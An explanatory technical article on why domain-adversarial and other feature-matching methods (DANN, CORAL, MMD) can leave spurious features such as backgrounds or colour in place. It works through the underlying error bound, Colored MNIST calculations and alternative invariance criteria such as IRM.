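# Why matching feature distributions across environments can leave spurious features in place

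## What feature matching is and what it was designed to do

Feature matching, or domain-invariant representation learning, is a family of methods for training a neural network on data from more than one source. Training pushes the network's internal features towards the same statistical distribution in every source, so that it is no longer possible to tell from the features where an input came from. Researchers developed the deep-learning versions in the mid-2010s for settings where a network had to work but labels were scarce. Later researchers applied the same methods to a different problem, hoping they would also remove misleading cues.

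Suppose a classifier is trained to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Its training set holds 1,000 photographs from two nature reserves: 475 waterbirds over water, 25 waterbirds over land, 475 landbirds over land and 25 landbirds over water. A rule that answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 950 of them. If the birds are small and blurred, and a rule based on bills and feet is right on only 900, then training for average accuracy favours the background rule. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists object backgrounds among the cues that learning systems commonly absorb, along with image texture and racial biases.

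Each reserve in the example is an environment, meaning a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. A hospital or a camera site could also be one. Many papers call environments "domains". An attribute is a property of the input other than the label, such as the background or the camera's colour cast. The shape of the bill is a core feature because its relation to the label should hold in new environments. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training photographs through an association that may not hold elsewhere.

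The photographs fall into four groups, one for each combination of label and background. The background rule scores 100% on the two large groups and 0% on the two small ones, so its average accuracy is 95% but its worst-group accuracy (the accuracy in the group where the model does worst) is 0%. At a third reserve, where half of each kind of bird appears over each background, the rule would be right only 50% of the time.

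The ordinary way to train a classifier $f$ is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, which minimizes the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

This average does not depend on which reserve or group a photograph belongs to, and the 50 awkward photographs contribute little to it. Feature matching adds a second term that does depend on the environment.

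### The domain-adversarial network

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is one of the most popular forms of feature matching. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced it, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) extended the theory and the experiments. Both papers assume a source environment with labelled examples and a target environment, where the network will have to work, with only unlabelled inputs.

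The network has three parts. A feature extractor $G_f$ turns an input $x$ into a vector $z=G_f(x)$, the representation. A label classifier $G_y$ predicts the label from $z$. A domain classifier $G_d$ takes the same $z$ and predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. Only the feature extractor and label classifier are used after training.

In the image experiments, each training step used a batch of 128 images, half from each environment. The label classifier's loss covers only the source half, where the labels are known, while the domain classifier's loss covers the whole batch, because the origin of every image is known. Each step updates the weights of each classifier to lower its own loss, and the weights of the feature extractor to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss. If the domain classifier can tell the reserves apart by a bluish tint, the extractor's update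 weakens the tint in $z$. The domain classifier then has to use some other difference, and the process repeats.

Standard training software moves all weights downhill on a single loss, which does not fit a network where one part has to go uphill. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. On the forward pass the layer leaves $z$ unchanged. On the backward pass, when the gradient of the domain loss travels towards the extractor, the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$. With learning rate $\mu$, label loss $\mathcal{L}_y$ and domain loss $\mathcal{L}_d$, the extractor's weights $\theta_f$ therefore follow

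$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right).$$

Without the minus sign before $\lambda$, the extractor would learn features that separate the environments more sharply, since that too lowers the domain loss.

The whole procedure searches for a saddle point of one objective. With $n$ source examples, $n'$ target examples and $N=n+n'$,

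$$E(\theta_f,\theta_y,\theta_d)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_y^i(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d)+\frac1{n'}\sum_{i=n+1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_d^i(\theta_f,\theta_d)\right).$$

The extractor and the label classifier minimize $E$, and the domain classifier maximizes it by minimizing its own loss. At a saddle point, neither side can improve by changing only its own weights.

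If the domain classifier is the best possible one for the current features and uses the usual logarithmic loss, the bracket equals $2\log 2-2\,\mathrm{JS}(P_S,P_T)$. Here $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the distributions of $z$ in the source and the target, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. Up to a constant, then, the extractor minimizes the label loss plus $2\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(P_S,P_T)$. The second term does not involve labels. This is marginal matching, which requires the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. A class-conditional variant compares the distributions separately within each class.

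The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two aims. At $\lambda=0$ the domain loss has no influence on the features, and training reduces to ERM on the source. If $\lambda$ is very large, the extractor does well by giving every image the same representation, which matches perfectly but is useless for telling birds apart. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised the weight gradually, using the rule $\lambda_p=2/(1+e^{-10p})-1$, where $p$ goes from 0 to 1 during training. The weight is about 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. Starting with a low weight limits the domain classifier's effect on the features while its predictions are still mostly noise.

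Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because the target has no labels to check the result against. In their smaller experiments, Ganin and colleagues used the trained network to predict labels for the target, trained a second network in the opposite direction, from target to source, using those predictions, and scored it on held-out source examples with known labels.

One image test of DANN used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a plain background, as the source. The target images were these digits blended with random patches of colour photographs. A network trained on the plain digits alone classified 52% of the blended ones correctly, DANN reached 77%, and a network trained on labelled target images reached 96%. Matching closed a little over half the gap without using any target labels. The same method did not help a network trained on MNIST read photographed house numbers, where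 accuracy stayed near 25%.

### CORAL and maximum mean discrepancy

A domain classifier is one way to measure how far apart two sets of features are. Other methods compute a distance directly and add it to the label loss, which avoids training a second network and searching for a saddle point.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares summary statistics. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, take the covariance matrices $C_S$ and $C_T$ of the $d$-dimensional features in the two environments, which record how strongly each feature varies and how the features vary together, and penalize their squared difference:

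$$\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2 .$$

The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ stands for the sum of the squared entries. This loss does not depend on the averages of the features, so adding a constant to every target feature leaves it unchanged. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use fixes this by matching means as well as covariances. Two distributions can still have the same means and covariances but different shapes, a limit that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges.

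Sun and Saenko tested the method on photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources: Amazon product pictures, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Averaged over the six ways of choosing a source and a target, accuracy was 72.1% with the penalty and 70.1% without adaptation. The gain was small, but the penalty clearly changed the features. In the Amazon-to-webcam case, the distance between the covariances grew at least a hundred times larger without it. CORAL remains in use, partly because it takes little computation. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) adds the same loss to a classifier of radiation spectra.

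Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can compare whole distributions. It starts from a kernel $k(z,z')$, a function that gives the similarity of two representations; the Gaussian kernel, for instance, is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant pairs. If $z,z'$ are independent draws from the source and $w,w'$ from the target, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_S,P_T)=\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,w).$$

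This is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity between the two. It is also the squared distance between the source and target means after the kernel maps each representation into a much larger space.

The choice of kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Kernels with this property are called "characteristic", and the linear kernel lacks it because it compares only averages, as *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes. In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) combined several kernels and applied the penalty to the last three layers of an image network, reasoning that late layers adapt most closely to the training data and transfer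 worst.

DANN, CORAL and MMD therefore share one form, a label loss plus $\lambda$ times a distance between feature distributions. They differ in which discrepancies the distance detects. Their standard versions all perform marginal matching.

### The error bound behind the method

Ganin and colleagues did not arrive at their objective by trial and error. They took it from a theorem that Shai Ben-David and co-workers published in 2006 and developed further in 2010. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a two-class classifier $h$ in the source and the target. For every $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers under consideration,

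$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\beta,\qquad \beta=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

A further term, omitted here, covers the error of estimating these quantities from finite samples. The divergence $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest difference between the two environments in how often a pair of classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ disagrees. The last term, $\beta$, is the smallest total error that any single classifier can achieve across both environments.

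To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\beta$. The classifier $h$ can be wrong in the target only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target exceeds their rate in the source by at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$. They disagree in the source only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

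The two parts of the training objective correspond to the first two terms. Minimizing the label loss lowers the source error, and matching lowers the divergence $d(S,T)$. Ganin and Lempitsky show that the best domain classifier yields an upper bound on this divergence if it is flexible enough to represent any pattern of disagreement between two label classifiers.

Training does not constrain $\beta$, because measuring it would require target labels, and the method is meant for cases where there are none. Once the label classifier works on features, the bound applies to those features, which the extractor changes during training. The usual argument that $\beta$ should be small is that a person can name the bird at either reserve, but that argument is about the photographs, not the features.

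Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a one-dimensional example of how matching can fail. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that interval. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere is perfect on both, so $\beta$, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier can reach, starts at 0. If the extractor adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly and the distributions match exactly. But the label is now 1 in the upper half for source inputs and in the lower half for target inputs. Any classifier of the matched feature is therefore wrong in exactly one environment at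 each point, so its two error rates add up to 1. Matching has raised $\beta$ from 0 to 1, and a classifier with no source error gets every target example wrong.

Ganin and Lempitsky stated the assumption that would exclude such cases, which is covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change between environments but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' example satisfies this condition before the transformation and violates it afterwards. The condition has to hold for the representation, and marginal matching does not enforce it.

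Some evidence also suggests that good transfer does not require low divergence. Ganin and colleagues examined features from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore corrupted inputs, on product reviews. These features improved accuracy on the target, even though they made the two environments easier to tell apart than the raw data did. They acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory, although running DANN on the same features lowered the divergence and raised accuracy further. The bound guarantees a low target error when all its terms are small, but it does not give the error itself.

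### Adaptation, generalization and robustness across groups

Three tasks now share the vocabulary of invariance, and the argument for matching differs from one to the next.

Ganin and colleagues, Sun and Saenko, and Long and colleagues all worked on unsupervised domain adaptation. In this task, the learner has labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from the target environment, where the classifier will run and needs to be accurate. For example, a hospital may have its own scans but no diagnoses for them. The bound applies directly because its divergence term includes the target's inputs. Even here, Wilson and Cook (2018) attach two conditions in *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*. A representation that suits both environments must exist, and the frequencies of the labels must not differ much between them. A difference in label frequencies between environments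 is called label shift.

Domain generalization uses labelled data from several environments to train a model that should predict well in an environment it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reuse DANN, CORAL and MMD for this purpose in DomainBed, their software for comparing such methods. Here the penalty compares the training environments with one another. Matching them does not limit how much the unseen environment can differ from them, and the divergence that matters, between the training environments and the unseen one, cannot be computed during training. These methods therefore have to assume that whatever is invariant across the training environments will remain so in the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge this when they write of "hopes that such invariances also hold in novel test domains".

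Robustness across groups need not involve a new environment. It is measured by worst-group accuracy, which depends on whether the classifier recognizes, for example, a waterbird over land, and the test images can be from the same two reserves as the training data. The matching penalty uses reserve labels but not background labels, so it compares environments rather than groups. Robustness across groups and robustness across environments are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use some of the same methods for both. For example, DomainBed includes group distributionally robust optimization but treats environments as the groups, giving extra weight to those with larger errors.

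Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit Martin Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) with the diagnosis that classifiers fail in new environments because they rely on spurious correlations, which are easy to fit and prone to change between training and test. The idea that matching should remove spurious features comes from this diagnosis. If those features are the ones that change, and matching removes what changes, then matching should remove them. But matching can miss a correlation that stays the same across the training environments and breaks in the test environment, because the penalty is computed only from the training environments.

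DANN's success with the blended digits does not fill that gap. The backgrounds differed between source and target, and the features had to become insensitive to them. But Ganin and colleagues chose the photographic patches at random, and the original digits all had the same plain background, so the background did not predict the digit in either environment. The network learned to tolerate a change in appearance without having to give up a cue that improved its accuracy on the training labels, as the bird classifier would have to.

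## Why an attribute with the same distribution everywhere passes the test

A background that predicts the label is harder to remove than the random backgrounds in DANN's blended digits. Using it lowers the label loss, so only the matching penalty can push the model to drop it, and the penalty does so only if the background makes the feature distribution differ between environments.

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) writes the marginal-matching requirement as

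$$P^{e}(\phi(X))=P^{e'}(\phi(X))$$

for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$, where $\phi(X)$ is the representation of an input $X$. The equation contains no label, so a feature can satisfy it and still be spurious. The argument has four steps:

1. The matching penalty depends only on the statistical dependence between the representation and the environment.
2. An attribute with the same distribution in every environment has no such dependence.
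3. The label loss falls when the representation gains a feature that helps to predict the training labels, even if the association is accidental.
4. Training can therefore keep the attribute, because keeping it lowers the label loss and adds nothing to the penalty.

Suppose that half the photographs at each bird reserve have water in the background. The penalty discourages the features from encoding a bluish tint found at only one reserve, but it doesn't discourage them from encoding the water, which is equally common at every reserve. A representation that records only whether there is water in the background satisfies the requirement exactly, and the background rule keeps its 95% accuracy on the training photographs.

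This reasoning is sound for a representation that contains only the attribute. The second step needs more care for real representations, which contain many features at once.

### The penalty does not involve the labels

In DANN, the first step follows from Ganin and colleagues' objective, in which the class label appears only in the label loss.

If we randomly shuffle the labels among the photographs within each reserve, many ducks will count as landbirds, but the domain loss for any fixed feature extractor will stay the same. After the shuffle, neither the bill nor the background is related to the label, so there is no longer any difference between a core feature and a spurious one. Since the domain loss doesn't change when that difference disappears, it cannot measure it.

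For two environments of equal weight, the Jensen–Shannon divergence in DANN's penalty equals the mutual information $I(Z;E)$ between the representation $Z$ and the environment $E$. Mutual information measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $E$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. No distance between feature distributions can detect an attribute whose distribution is the same in every environment, and a cruder distance, such as CORAL's, can also miss an attribute whose distribution differs.

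The distributions do not have to match exactly. If water fills the background of 50% of the photographs at one reserve and 60% at the other, a representation of the background alone has a penalty of about $0.010\lambda$ in natural-log units. In the same units, guessing between two equally common classes gives a label loss of 0.693, and a cue that is right 95% of the time lowers it to about 0.20. At $\lambda=1$, the penalty is far smaller than this reduction.

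### Matching one feature and matching several together

If an attribute has the same distribution in every environment, so does every feature computed from that attribute alone. But a representation that combines the attribute with something else may have a different distribution in each environment. Suppose two reserves each have equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and equal numbers of water and land backgrounds, but birds appear over their usual background 95% of the time at the first reserve and 85% at the second. Bird type and background each have the same distribution at both reserves, but their joint distribution differs. A domain classifier given both could use the unusual combinations to help tell the reserves apart, since they are three times as common at the second.

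In an extreme example from the domain adaptation literature, the inputs are points $(x_1,x_2)$ in the square $[-1,1]^2$. Source points are spread evenly over the upper-right and lower-left quadrants, where the two coordinates have the same sign, and target points are spread evenly over the other two. In both environments the label is 1 if $x_1>0$ and 0 otherwise.

Under this labelling function, the rule "answer 1 if $x_2>0$" makes no errors in the source, where upper-right points have label 1 and lower-left points have label 0. The same rule is wrong on every point in the target, where lower-right points have label 1 and upper-left points have label 0. The rule "answer 1 if $x_1>0$" is right in all four quadrants.

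Each coordinate on its own is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both environments, so a representation that keeps only $x_1$ matches exactly, and so does one that keeps only $x_2$. A representation that keeps both does not, because the sign of $x_1x_2$ identifies the environment without error. The network must therefore drop one coordinate. Either choice allows zero error on the source labels, so the training objective has the same value for both, although one transfers perfectly and the other fails on every target point.

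In the error bound, the joint-error term $\beta$ is 0 for the original points because the rule based on $x_1$ is perfect. Once only $x_2$ remains, any classifier is right in exactly one environment at each value, so $\beta$ rises to 1. It is also 1 in Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, but the extractor there had to shift the two environments by different amounts, while here it only has to ignore one coordinate. Dropping either coordinate hides the fact that the two environments have no region of the square in common.

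Failing the test is also poor evidence that a feature is spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a regression problem in which a cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an effect $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The rule for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is the same everywhere, but the distribution of $X_1$ changes, so marginal matching rejects $X_1$. It also rejects every other linear feature $aX_1+bX_2$ except a constant, because the feature's variance, $\sigma^2[(a+b)^2+b^2]+b^2$, is equal in the two environments only when $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

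Marginal matching keeps the core feature and removes the spurious one when only the spurious feature's distribution changes across environments. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a constrained example of this kind where matching should work well. But in the same work, the core feature is valuable because its relation to the label stays the same across environments, which is a different criterion from having a stable distribution.

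### When the label loss rewards a spurious feature

With enough data and a flexible label classifier, adding an attribute $A$ to a representation $Z$ lowers the best achievable logarithmic loss by $I(Y;A\mid Z)$. This conditional mutual information measures how much information $A$ adds about the label $Y$ beyond what $Z$ provides. It is never negative, and it depends only on the training distribution, so an accidental association lowers the loss as much as a lasting one of the same strength.

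If every bill in the photographs were clear enough to identify the bird, the background would add no information about the label to a representation that already included the bill. The third step of the argument is therefore strictly true only when the core features leave some doubt about the label, as they do for small and blurred birds.

Practical training can favour the spurious feature even when the core feature determines the label exactly. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a case where the label is a million times a core input, and a spurious input is about a million times the label. A regression on the core input needs huge coefficients, while a regression on the spurious input needs tiny ones. With twice as many input dimensions as examples, many solutions fit the data perfectly, and standard training procedures tend towards the one with the smallest coefficients, which is the one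 that relies on the spurious input. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows why a perfect core feature offers less protection than the formula suggests.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) also examines why ERM relies on spurious features, under conditions chosen to exclude easy explanations. The conditions include that the core features have the same distribution in every environment, that the spurious feature takes only two values in training, and that the core and spurious features are independent within each class. The paper acknowledges that the first condition may look unrealistic, since the kinds of cow in photographs could well vary from place to place, but notes that ERM fails more easily without it. The first condition also guarantees that the core features pass the marginal matching test, so any failure can't be due to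 matching having rejected them.

*Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* (2022) notes that matching methods assume domain-invariant features exist and correlate strongly with the labels. It warns that these methods may fail when the labels correlate more strongly with spurious features than with the true invariant ones. The two assumptions don't rule out a spurious attribute that is equally common in every environment, because such an attribute can meet both.

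In *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) call features "spurious invariant features" if they are invariant across all the training environments but change in the unseen one. Their example is a classifier for cows and camels that learns the colour of the ground, because the cows stand in green fields and the camels in yellow desert. They note that enough environments could expose such features, for instance if one contained a cow in a desert, but that collecting labelled data from all possible environments is impractical. For marginal matching, however, the number of environments matters less than whether the attribute's frequency varies among them.

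### Colored MNIST in full

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test whether a network can discard a cue that is more predictive in training than the core feature. They give MNIST's handwritten digits a preliminary label of 0 for digits 0–4 and 1 for digits 5–9, then flip a quarter of these labels at random to get the final labels. They colour an image red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but reverse the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Below, *shape* means whether the digit is 0–4 or 5–9.

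The label noise limits predictions from shape to 75% accuracy in every environment. Predictions from colour are more accurate than that in both training environments and much less accurate in the test environment. Arjovsky and colleagues varied the strength of colour's correlation with the label between the training environments, hoping that a method could use this variation to eliminate colour.

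*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, drawn independently given a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This makes the relevant quantities easy to calculate. The figures below are calculated for this two-bit version, not measured on trained networks, and assume ideal classifiers and, unless a sample size is given, unlimited data.

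| Environment | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Red images | Shape agrees with colour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training, weaker colour cue | 75% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Training, stronger colour cue | 75% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Test | 75% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

Because the labels are balanced, reversing the colour with probability $p$ makes the share of red images $\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12p=\tfrac12$, whatever $p$ is. Colour on its own therefore has the same distribution in all three environments. Comparing that distribution would not reveal that colour is spurious, even with the unlabelled test images that a domain-adaptation method would have. Kamath and colleagues consider the whole family of environments in which shape keeps its accuracy and $p$ takes any value between 0 and 1. Colour is split evenly in every member of that family, so it would pass the marginal test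 even with infinitely many training environments.

The exact match in colour depends on the labels being balanced. If 60% of the images in both training environments had label 1, red would make up 56% of one and 58% of the other, while shape would still have the same frequency in both. Exact matching would then reject colour and accept shape. But the penalty for using colour alone would be only about $0.0004\lambda$, which at ordinary values of $\lambda$ is too small to outweigh colour's predictive value.

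#### What exact matching allows

A network that keeps both shape and colour does not match exactly. Shape and colour agree when both are right about the label or both are wrong. In the two training environments this happens with probability

$$0.75\times0.90+0.25\times0.10=0.70\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.75\times0.80+0.25\times0.20=0.65.$$

The joint distribution of the two features therefore depends on the environment, even though neither feature's distribution does on its own. Exact matching has to remove this dependence, and there are few ways to do that.

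A deterministic representation sorts the four combinations of shape and colour into bins and records only the bin. Let $A$ be the probability that shape and colour agree. The two agreeing combinations each have probability $A/2$, and the two disagreeing ones each have probability $(1-A)/2$. A bin with $a$ agreeing and $b$ disagreeing combinations therefore has probability $[aA+b(1-A)]/2$, which is the same at $A=0.70$ and $A=0.65$ only if $a=b$. Each bin must therefore contain either one agreeing and one disagreeing combination, or all four combinations. Of the 15 ways to sort four items into bins, three satisfy this: one records shape, one records colour, and one is constant, with all four combinations in a single bin.

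A random representation of shape and colour that matches exactly across environments cannot achieve higher training accuracy than colour alone. Any such representation carries at most as much information as one that reveals shape on a random share of the images and colour on the rest.

Training then picks the matched option with the lowest label loss. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the size of each of the two training environments as 30,000 images. Because they are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly on 85% of the training images on average. The label losses in this table are again in natural-log units.

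| Representation | Training accuracy | Training label loss | Exactly matched | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Constant | 50% | 0.693 | yes | 50% |
| Shape | 75% | 0.562 | yes | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 0.423 | yes | 10% |
| Shape and colour | 85% | 0.354 | no | 10% |

Colour has the lowest loss of the three matched representations. Changing $\lambda$ cannot alter that order, because the penalty is zero for all three. Exact marginal matching on Colored MNIST therefore discards shape, the feature that transfers.

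A network that keeps both features does no better on the test images. Kamath and colleagues derive the ERM predictor for squared error with labels coded as plus and minus one. When shape and colour indicate the same label, the predictor's output is about 0.89 towards that label. When they disagree, it is about 0.31 towards the label indicated by colour. The predicted label therefore always follows colour, with shape affecting only the confidence, and it is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

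#### How weak the signal is

Whether real training would discard anything depends on the size of the penalty for keeping both features. The best domain classifier bets on the environment with the stronger colour cue when shape and colour agree, and on the other when they disagree. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12(0.70+0.35)=0.525,$$

against 50% for guessing. Ganin and colleagues report the separation of two environments as a proxy distance, $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell them apart. The scale runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation. An error rate of 47.5% gives 0.1.

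A domain classifier needs to use the interaction between the two features to reach even 52.5% accuracy. The simplest version of DANN uses logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. If the features are shape and colour coded as plus and minus one, both have mean zero in both environments. Logistic regression then cannot achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, so the pair already counts as matched under this test.

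CORAL can detect the difference, because it compares covariances. With the same coding, each feature has variance 1, and the covariance between them is $2A-1$, or 0.4 in one environment and 0.3 in the other. The two covariance matrices differ by 0.1 in each of their two off-diagonal entries. With $d=2$ features, the loss that Sun and Saenko define is

$$\frac{1}{4\times2^2}\left(0.1^2+0.1^2\right)=0.00125.$$

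The number depends on the scale of the features, and halving both of them divides it by 16.

For DANN with the best possible domain classifier, the penalty for keeping both features is about $0.0029\lambda$. Adding shape to colour lowers the label loss from 0.423 to 0.354, a drop of 0.068 before rounding. Using both features therefore gives a lower objective than using colour alone until $\lambda$ reaches about 24. In Ganin and colleagues' image experiments, $\lambda$ never rose above 1, and at such weights matching barely changes the ERM solution.

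Small batches make the difference even harder to detect. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* defines the covariances in the CORAL loss separately for each training batch. With 64 images from each environment, the five-point difference in agreement has a standard error of about eight points. Chance differences between the off-diagonal covariances would add about 0.0034 to the CORAL loss on average, nearly three times the true value. With 30,000 images per environment, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and the difference is clear. An optimizer could respond to the difference over enough steps, but each step provides very little evidence of it.

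#### A stronger signal does not favour shape

Adding unlabelled test images raises the DANN penalty for keeping both shape and colour considerably, to about $0.144\lambda$. The two features agree on 30% of the test images but 67.5% of the pooled training images, so a domain classifier given both features and equal numbers of training and test images can reach about 69% accuracy. At $\lambda=1$, label loss plus penalty is then 0.499 for the pair, 0.423 for colour and 0.562 for shape.

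The penalty is now large enough to make the network drop one of the two features, and it drops shape because shape is less useful for predicting the training labels. Of these options, even a domain-adaptation method with access to the images it will run on would use colour, and it would misclassify 90% of them.

For colour alone, the terms of the error bound that training can measure are low, with an error of 0.15 on the training environments and zero divergence from the test environment. The problem appears only in the term $\beta$, which rises to 0.95 from 0.50 for shape and colour together, where following shape is the best single rule. Calculating $\beta$ requires the test labels.

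## Which kinds of matching detect a spurious attribute

Colour passes marginal matching on Colored MNIST even though it predicts the label better in one training environment than in the other. Two other kinds of invariance take the label into account, so with ideal training both reject colour. Even then, both accept an attribute whose association with the label is equally strong in every training environment.

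### Three definitions of invariance

Let $\phi(X)$ be the representation, $Y$ the label and $E$ the environment an example comes from. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch write the main criteria as statistical independence conditions. Here $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given".

- Marginal matching: $\phi(X)\perp E$
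- Class-conditional matching: $\phi(X)\perp E\mid Y$
- Stable label prediction: $Y\perp E\mid \phi(X)$

DANN is designed for marginal matching. A conditional adversarial network adapts it for class-conditional matching by making the domain classifier tell the environments apart within each class. For the bird photographs, it would compare waterbirds at one reserve with waterbirds at the other, and landbirds with landbirds.

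*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a conditionally invariant component as a feature that has the same distribution within each class in every source environment and in the target. It uses a separate term for features that meet this condition across the sources but not necessarily in the target. The distinction matters because the target has no labels, so we can check the condition only across the sources during training.

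Stable label prediction requires each value of the representation to give the same label probabilities in every environment, but the values can be more common in one environment than in another. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals that treat different proportions of smokers. If smoking has the same relation to a lung cancer diagnosis at every hospital, smoking status meets this requirement, although marginal matching would reject it.

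Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, is a method for pursuing stable label prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\tilde w}R^e(\tilde w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. In general this is weaker than the independence statement, since the label's distribution could change in ways that leave the best classifier the same. For a two-class label, logarithmic loss and an unrestricted classifier, the two requirements coincide on representation values that occur in every environment, because the best output at each value is the probability of the label.

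The constraint contains a separate minimization for each environment, which makes the problem too hard to solve directly. The usual approximation, IRMv1, lets the network output a score $f(x)$, multiplies it by a dummy weight $w$ fixed at 1, and minimizes

$$\sum_e\left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative is zero in an environment when slightly enlarging or shrinking all the scores would not lower the loss there. A network that is too confident in one environment and not confident enough in another incurs a penalty in both.

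### Three cases with equal label frequencies

Suppose the attribute is colour, either red or green, and half the examples in each of two environments have label 1. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the value for the first environment, then the second. The last three columns show whether each criterion accepts a representation that records only colour.

| Case | Red, given label 1 | Red, given label 0 | Red overall | Label 1, given red | Marginal matching | Class-conditional matching | Stable label prediction |
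|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Association varies, frequency constant | 90%, 80% | 10%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 90%, 80% | keeps | rejects | rejects |
| Association and frequency constant | 95%, 95% | 5%, 5% | 50%, 50% | 95%, 95% | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Frequency varies | 95%, 95% | 5%, 25% | 50%, 60% | 95%, 79% | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The top row is Colored MNIST. Class-conditional matching compares the share of red images within label 1 between environments. The shares are 90% and 80%, so it rejects colour. Stable label prediction compares the probability of label 1 among red images, which is also 90% and 80% because the labels are balanced.

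When label frequencies are the same in every environment, class-conditional matching is the strictest of the three criteria. The joint distribution of representation and label is the frequency of each label multiplied by the distribution of the representation within that label. If both factors are the same in every environment, so are the joint distribution and everything calculated from it, including the overall distribution of the representation and the probability of each label given the representation. A representation that passes class-conditional matching therefore passes the other two tests, but it may fail them if label frequencies differ between environments.

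All three criteria reject colour in the bottom row, as they must when the attribute has only two values. The overall share of label 1 is a weighted average of its shares among red and green examples. If red becomes more common, the weights change, and the average can stay at 50% only if one of the two shares also changes or if the shares were already equal, in which case colour carried no information about the label.

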